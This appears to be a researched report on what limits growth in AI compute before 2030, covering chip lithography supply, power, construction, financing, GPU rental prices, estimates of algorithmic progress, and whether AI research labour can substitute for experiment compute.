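This example partly weakens Patel's argument, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the 20x improvement comes from better design and networking. A new 7 nm chip could have some of those improvements. Patel accepts this but argues that other improvements need the finer process, and that any gain from joining more 7 nm processors in one package would also be available at 3 nm.

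Memory also limits the benefit. Up to 0.9 million of the 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt are for memory, and 7 nm processors would still need that memory. If no processor used EUV, the limit in gigawatts would slightly more than double, unless memory makers also returned to older methods. The older factories could provide some extra compute before 2030 if prices rose high enough to justify chips that use more electricity for the same work. Patel thinks this is possible but unlikely.

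### Chinese machines

China has had no access to EUV machines since 2019, when the United States pressed the Dutch government to block a sale. It is developing its own, but they are unlikely to add much to the world's supply before 2030. Patel expects China to have working machines by then but not to make many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working laboratory machine to mass production.

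Using ASML's history as a baseline, Low and colleagues project large-scale commercial production with Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s, and with Chinese immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV, in the mid-2030s. One company's experience is a weak basis for a forecast, and China benefits from strong state support and from knowing which approach worked. But to matter by 2030, China would have to turn a prototype into a reliable factory tool several times faster than ASML did.

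The two forecasts differ more on DUV. Patel is sure that China will make DUV machines without foreign parts by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year, though he calls the number a shot in the dark. Low and colleagues give a date for a harder milestone, large-scale production of 7 nm chips, which a simple DUV machine can't achieve.

Until then, China can expand its 7 nm production with imported machines. It bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy some immersion models under Dutch export rules. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute in 2031 at about 15%, or some 56 gigawatts, and Chinese factories could make many of the processors for it without EUV. That will be harder if the US Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill meant to stop the remaining sales of immersion machines to China.

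## Whether electricity, construction or money runs short before chips

Power shortages and construction delays held up some data centres in 2026, but money looks more likely than either to limit AI compute before chip supply does. Budgets alone could account for the 2.5x yearly growth in the amount of compute added, and some rental prices for AI chips fell in November 2026 after rising for most of the year.

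### Electricity

Patel measures data centres by the power their servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add 20–30%, so the 20 gigawatts he expected the United States to add in 2026 would need 24 to 26 gigawatts of supply, plus spare power plants to cover repairs and breakdowns.

Electricity could run short before chips because new data centres have to wait for permits and a grid connection. A company can build its own power plant instead, but only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant. Together they could supply about 60 gigawatts a year to all their customers. Patel's 200 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030 would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of power. Elon Musk has said that the wait for the blades of one turbine he looked at extends beyond 2030.

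Patel answers that data centres can use worse generators, such as aircraft engines, ship engines, large diesel-type engines and fuel cells. He counts 16 suppliers of gas-fuelled equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. He expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

These generators cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centres could pay as much as $3,500. For a gigawatt of servers, which needs up to 1.3 gigawatts of supply, the difference is:

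1.3 million kilowatts × $2,000 = $2.6 billion

That adds about 5% to the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of data centres. Patel also estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

The existing grid also has spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build it for the hottest days of the year. Patel estimates that using batteries and backup plants during those few peak hours could free about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, though he says the regulation is difficult.

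By his figures, AI companies can afford the power, but it may not arrive on time. Orders for generators can slip, and spending more doesn't always secure a permit. *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?* in Hospodářské noviny reports that investors began to expect more local and state obstacles to data centres after the American elections in November 2026. These would mostly affect projects not yet started. China has a similar timing problem. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the market data firm SMM, calls power infrastructure a key constraint because grid construction can't speed up as much as computing has.

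### Construction

Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about 2.1 years, only slightly less than the two to three years a chip factory takes. But a data centre can open in stages. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus grew from 398 megawatts in October 2025 to 910 megawatts in March 2026. Many companies can also build data centres at many sites at once, while very few know how to make advanced chips. Musk wants a factory that makes a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but developing the manufacturing process would take much longer.

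Building data centres takes many skilled workers. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 20 gigawatts at once would take about 83,000 people, and 100 gigawatts would take more than 400,000. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel agrees that labour is a big constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He also expects companies to save labour by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, including the cooling and power equipment.

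So far the delays have had a small effect on total spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together still spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

### What the spending buys

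These companies are the largest of the hyperscalers, the firms that run the biggest data centres. Epoch AI puts the growth of hyperscalers' capital spending at about 1.7x per year. Since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has also bought 1.49x as much performance each year, after inflation. Multiplying the two gives:

1.7 × 1.49 = 2.53

This is almost exactly the measured growth of additions, so a chip shortage isn't needed to explain the 2.5x. But the match doesn't show that money is the limit, because spending multiplied by performance per dollar gives the compute sold whether chip supply or buyers' budgets set the limit. If a factory can make only 100 chips and sells them for $30,000 each, its customers will spend $3 million, even if they have $5 million available.

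The match is also partly luck. Capital spending covers much more than chips, and some of it is for equipment that will be used in later years. Google's 2026 budget, for example, includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over the longer term it grows by nearer 1.3x per year, which would give 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2x, close to Dean's forecast of 2.25x.

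If the whole industry had to match OpenAI's 4x yearly growth in compute, spending would need to grow by:

4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7x per year

Epoch AI suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027. The required spending would then be:

| Growth of additions | Growth of performance per dollar | Growth of spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.49x | 1.7x | $1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
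| 4x | 1.49x | 2.7x | $1 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 4x | 1.3x | 3.1x | $1 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $29 trillion |

A trillion dollars is about 3% of US output, so $19 trillion would be almost 60%. Even if additions kept growing at 2.5x, they would cost about 14% of US output by 2030. Epoch AI thinks 4x growth would be feasible only if AI itself made the economy grow dramatically faster.

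The table slightly understates the problem because it covers additions to the stock, not the total stock. If last year's additions make up 60% of the stock, additions have to rise 5x for the stock to grow 4x in the first year (1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4). Spending would have to rise 3.4x that year and 2.7x each year after that.

### How much more companies can borrow

The four largest spenders plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for hyperscalers in 2027 if the trend continues. Their own businesses can no longer pay for that much growth. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's forecast that the four will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses bring in. If the forecast starts in 2026, it implies that spending will fall after that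 year, so the gap could well be larger.

The companies are covering part of the gap with debt. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about 40% of the four companies' planned investment, not counting deals that keep debt off their balance sheets.

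The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others, though it does not predict that lending will stop. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that some private credit funds have become more selective about which data centres they finance, and that stress at one firm can make borrowing harder for similar projects.

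Weaker borrowers would probably run short of money first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still have very strong balance sheets. But S&P has downgraded Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). OpenAI has arranged to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, roughly 15 times its current yearly revenue. In late November that revenue was barely higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*.

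### How rents show what is short

The rent for an old chip helps show whether chips are scarce. If factories could make unlimited numbers of new chips, an H100 would lose value whenever a better chip came out. In Patel's illustration, its rent falls from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. When new chips are scarce, the rent depends instead on the value of what the old chip can produce. An H100 can produce more and better output with GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, than it could with GPT-4, so its rent can rise as it ages.

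High rents show only that working chips are scarce. Unsold chips and servers help to show why:

| What is short | Rents for installed chips | New chips and servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rise | Sell out |
| Electricity or buildings | Rise | Pile up, waiting for a site |
| Money to build data centres | Rise | Go unsold |
| Money or demand among customers who rent | Fall | Go unsold |

A shortage of money can therefore raise or lower chip rents. Early in 2026 server makers raised their prices by far more than the increase in memory costs, so some data-centre operators delayed or dropped projects. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that this made GPUs scarcer on the rental market.

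### Rents in 2026

Until October most of the evidence pointed to a shortage of chips. SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Epoch AI gives a similar figure for the rise in rents, about 30%. Patel knew of AI developers who had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three years, for chips that cost their owners about $1.40 an hour to buy and run. These were the highest prices he had seen. Most chips are rented under older long-term contracts at fixed prices.

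Rents kept rising after that. On 1 October Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its hourly list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, 2026). In late October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published data from Ornn, which tracks computing prices, showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Even the A100, from 2020, cost more to rent than in January. AI shares were already falling by then, so investors lost confidence while rents were still rising.

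In November the market turned, at least in part. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, with sellers cutting prices to clear their stocks of servers. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives some of the figures:

- Ornn's hourly price for a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.
- The head of Featherless AI, which runs models for customers, rented Blackwell chips for three to five years at up to 20% below the October average.
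- An executive at a company of the same kind said that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks.
- At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of those present wanted to sell and 23% to buy.

SpaceX cut its asking price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A shortage of money or demand among renters would lead to falling rents and unsold servers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups rented more servers than they need and are now trying to rent out the excess. Renters also have less reason to pay high prices, because the price of AI output had fallen sharply by November and customers' spending on it had slowed, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026). But some of the drop in rents may come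 from extra supply. New American rules aim to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which could free those chips for other customers.

The fall is also small compared with the earlier rise. If B200 rents rose 120% before dropping 8.8%, they were still about twice their January level (2.2 × 0.912 = 2.0). According to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, TechCrunch reported on 3 December that the main price indexes had stayed fairly stable, though most of the indexes' data come from specialist rental companies rather than the hyperscalers, which account for most demand.

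Large and small customers may be facing different markets. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for two of Nvidia's newest products, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November. Musk replied that prices are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large groups with fast connections, according to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. His company SpaceX rents out such groups, so he has an interest in saying this. His claim would still make sense if start-ups were running out of money while the leading developers, which need thousands of connected chips for training, remained short of compute. One test will be whether Anthropic and Google keep their contracts with SpaceX, which both can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

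## How fast algorithms improve, and why they do not keep pace with hardware

In recent years the supply of AI chips has grown about 2.5x per year, and the efficiency of AI algorithms perhaps 3x. Factories have to make every chip, and each one adds only its own compute. A better algorithm can get more out of every chip already running, but someone has to discover it and then test it, often in expensive experiments. Researchers can't schedule a discovery the way chipmakers order machines two years ahead.

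### How software gains spread

To double the compute stock that existed at the end of 2025, the industry would have to make more chips than it sold that year. A training method that halves the compute a model needs has much the same effect on training and requires no new chips.

Adoption still takes time. A new training method helps only models trained after developers learn of it, while a faster way of running models often works with existing ones. Rivals catch up quickly, partly through distillation, or training a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models (those anyone can download) that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

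Engineers have to redo some software work for each new set of machines. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the code and get back to 60%. They may see this as a 1.5x gain in training efficiency, but the company now has more chips at the same utilisation as before the purchase. Utilisation is already part of the formula for training compute, so anyone who also counts this work as algorithmic progress counts it twice. Such gains are also limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

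### A worked example

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to compare what it took to train an old and a new model with the same score. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 for about $43,000. Nanochat, a recent model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, the price of three hours on eight H100s. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years.

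Only part of this saving is algorithmic. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, code that uses the chips better 2.5x, and better training data 8x, which multiply to 600x. The yearly rate depends on which of these to include:

| What counts as progress | Saving over seven years | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5x | 1.3x |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40x | 1.7x |
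| Learning algorithms, data and faster code | 100x | 1.9x |
| All of these and cheaper hardware | 600x | 2.5x |

The 40x fits the usual definition best, because faster code only performs the same FLOP in less time. The choice of test also affects the comparison. Nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational texts and GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, so a test of knowledge and reasoning favours nanochat.

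Models with exactly the same score are rare, so researchers often estimate how a score would change with more compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match its score, which implied an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x per year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32x and about 3,100x.

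### From 3x to 10x per year

The often quoted rate of 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives its main result: the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. As a yearly rate:

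2^(12 ÷ 8.4) = 2.7x

The interval is equivalent to 1.8x to 6.3x per year, close to the 2x to 6x that Bengio and colleagues say the evidence can't rule out. A later calculation with updated data widened it to 1.5x to 64x. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result a lot, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

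A newer approach tries to use many tests at once. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

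score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply it rises. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place all models and benchmarks on one scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The next step is to separate algorithms from compute. If *F* is the training compute, then:

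*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

The number *k* says how much capability rises with compute, and *b* how good the methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

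e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This 6x estimate has a range of 1x to 50x, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. The second Llama generation alone gives 4x per year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. For the models with the best algorithms, which are not always the most capable ones, the central estimate is about 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

In the same fit, *k* is 0.168, so a 5x annual increase in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 to capability each year, slightly less than the 0.30 from better algorithms. On this evidence, compute and algorithms each account for about half of the progress.

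Estimates from 2026 don't agree any better. In February, Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, gave a best guess of 10x per year in an essay for Epoch AI, counting all stages of training. The essay also lists Scher's 2025 estimate of 20x. To study whether AI research could speed itself up, Tadepalli averaged four earlier measurements, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models, and got 2.5x. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses 3x, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites rates from 3x to 60x.

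| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 models | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Scher, 2025 | 20x | 2x–200x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best algorithms | 9x | 3x–40x |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

The ranges are wide partly because researchers know the training compute of few models, and an estimate based on a single pair of models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that were one month's progress, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

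The higher estimates are also hard to reconcile with how little the design of the models has changed. GPT-2 came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. At 10x per year, methods would have become nearly a million times more efficient between the two, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho also finds this suspicious and thinks better data and growing scale explain much of the measured progress.

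### Which innovations made the difference

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the gain by experiment. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They tested changes to:

- the activation function, which sets how each artificial neuron responds to its input
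- the positional encoding, which tells the model the order of the words
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each point in training
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments

Most of these changes helped only a little. The choice of schedule hardly mattered, and even normalisation and the optimiser gave less than 2x each. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), gives a predicted improvement of 21.7x over the older LSTM design, but the measured improvement was 7.9x.

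Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other research: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Even with these included, the total is 76x. The estimate in the 2024 study was about 22,000x for 2012 to 2023, almost 300 times as much.

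Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the training runs. An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. In both, more compute lowers the part of the loss that training can remove. Each tenfold increase lowers it by about 19% in a modern Transformer but only 14% in an LSTM, so the Transformer's lead grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2017, when the Transformer was invented, gives an advantage of about 77 times.

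A Transformer without the later improvements to its parts gained 18.5% from each tenfold increase in compute, almost as much as the modern one. These improvements therefore help by about the same factor at any scale. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the gain from extra compute.

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into size. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the model 29 times larger and the training data only 3.5 times larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, by around 10 times each in this case. By a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰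 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. These savings apply only if developers had followed the earlier rule, which is unclear for many models.

Put together, the changes give this reconstruction for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
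| All other changes counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so a 100x gain counts twice as much as a 10x gain. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on this scale. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1x per year, and the 2024 study's figure of 22,000x is 6.5 times larger. Better data and many small innovations may explain the difference.

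The 352x is an extrapolation from very small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the final experiments took three days on eight old GPUs. The reconstruction extends the LSTM results to runs about 100,000 times larger. If the difference in slope between the two designs were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485x to about 36,000x, even with the curves matched to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap with Transformers. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than any particular figure for 2023.

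### Progress that appears only because compute grew

Suppose a developer switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of its training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the usual methods would put algorithmic progress at about 40% per year, even though the developer's algorithms had not changed since 2018.

The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% per year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

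Algorithms would have improved much more slowly if compute had not grown. Gundlach and colleagues think efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have risen only about 20x since 2012, or 1.3x per year, compared with 2.1x per year for models whose compute kept growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison at 10¹⁸ FLOP, using higher figures from an earlier version of their paper. In that comparison, efficiency doubles every 13 months with fixed compute and every 7 months with growing compute. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from a single invention, the Transformer.

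This is a problem for forecasts based on effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies annual growth of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms to get 11x, which it rounds down to 10x. That is a reasonable description of the past. But a forecast of a chip shortage would be misleading if it lowered the hardware and investment rates and left algorithms at 3x, because part of the 3x came from larger training runs.

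A developer with few chips may never notice an innovation that helps only in large runs, because it can look unimpressive in a small test. Forethought adds that such innovations become easier to notice as compute grows. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

It is still uncertain how much of the progress depends on scale. In the reconstruction, mixture-of-experts models have a fixed gain of 2x, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7x and 20x, both growing with compute, which would make the scale-dependent share even larger. However, Ho notes that models improved a lot in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that improvement more easily than algorithms that need ever larger runs.

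### Better data

Most studies of pretraining can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tried to do so by taking a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then training small models on many combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12x over the six years, and newer recipes reduced it by 3.7x.

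Newer data and recipes together saved less than their separate figures suggest. The joint improvement was 1.57x per year, or about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x would give 44x. This resembles the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found among algorithms.

The result may overstate the importance of data for leading models. A small model can learn from only a limited amount of text and benefits greatly from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also argue that the main value of newer recipes was to make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Their small runs couldn't show that benefit.

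Gains from better data selection could also run out, because most of the collections tested were drawn from the same archive of web pages. Developers now supplement such text with material from paid experts and text written by other models. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation alone doesn't improve on the most capable models.

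### Training after pretraining, and reasoning

Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, in which developers refine a pretrained model. They often use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Studies of pretraining don't measure these gains, and developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to measure a trend.

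The best available figure is for the arrival of reasoning models, which improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement as being as large as the Transformer's, at least on some benchmarks. Because this figure covers a single jump, it doesn't give a yearly rate.

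Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. If a model never solves a task, training has no successful attempts to reinforce, and small models stop improving sooner than large ones. Forethought considers this dependence on scale likely but finds no conclusive evidence for it.

Because reasoning models use more compute for inference, comparing training compute alone makes them look more efficient than they are. Forethought reported in November 2026 that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than was used to train them. Even so, Redwood Research found that on tasks near the limit of what each model could do, the cost of AI relative to human work had not risen from one frontier model to the next.

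### Cheaper inference

Inference has become cheaper about as fast as training, or faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x per year. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. For open models, whose prices reflect costs better, the paper attributes about 3x per year to algorithms. On one test of graduate-level science, the figure was 3.2x, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. Tadepalli warns that this estimate comes from few models over a short period.

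Several kinds of improvement contribute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* mentions speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next words and the large one only checks them, and better handling of the model's working memory. Newer models can also reach the same answer in fewer steps.

Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the decline. Each time developers train a better large model, they can use it to train a better small one, which then does work that used to require a large model. If Byrnes is right, small models would improve more slowly once developers stopped training better large ones.

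## Whether more research effort can replace scarce compute

A developer with AI systems as good as its best researchers could run a huge number of copies at once. Their discoveries would let it run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, which would make further discoveries. If progress kept accelerating this way on a fixed number of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, and a chip shortage would do little to hold AI back. But testing new algorithms takes compute. If the AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, adding more of them would achieve little.

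Forecasters disagree mainly about how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The only direct estimate, based on data from four AI companies, supports opposite conclusions depending on how experiments are counted.

### A production function for research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

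Applied to AI research, the symbols mean:

- Y is the speed at which algorithms improve
- K is experiment compute
- L is research labour, whether human or AI
- α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1
- ρ says how easily one input can replace the other

Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, follows from ρ:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output. As ρ becomes very negative, the formula approaches the min function. At ρ = 0 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α), and output can grow without limit even if only one input grows.

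Suppose K stays at 1, the weights are equal (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.4. With 100 times as much labour, L^ρ is 100^(−0.4) = 0.158, so:

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.158)^(−2.5) = 3.9

As labour grows further, the labour term shrinks towards zero. Even with unlimited labour, progress can be at most 0.5^(−2.5) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times today's speed. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 2^5 = 32 times.

| Research labour (today = 1) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
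|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.0x | 3.2x |
| 100 | 3.9x | 6.0x | 7.7x | 10x |
| 1,000 | 4.9x | 10x | 18x | 32x |
| 1 million | 5.6x | 24x | 109x | 1,000x |
| Unlimited | 5.7x | 32x | 1,024x | no ceiling |

The value of ρ hardly matters when research labour increases tenfold, but when it increases a millionfold, research could speed up sixfold or a thousandfold depending on ρ.

The ceiling also depends on α. If a developer spends its research budget sensibly, α should be close to the share of the budget that goes to compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put this share at 59–75% and use two-thirds as their central figure.

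A survey at OpenAI gives a similar result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what researchers would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those losses would hurt equally, the Cobb–Douglas function implies:

0.7^α = 0.6^(1−α), so α = 0.59

This is only a rough check, since it combines the medians of two hypothetical questions. But compute should probably have more than half the weight, which lowers the maximum speedup. If compute's weight α is two-thirds, unlimited labour would speed up research by a factor of at most 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

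### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the production function gives:

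ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w their wage and r the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). That would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then counted experiments at the scale of leading models instead of raw compute, because a realistic test of a new idea may need more compute as models grow. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of full-size experiments it could run. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

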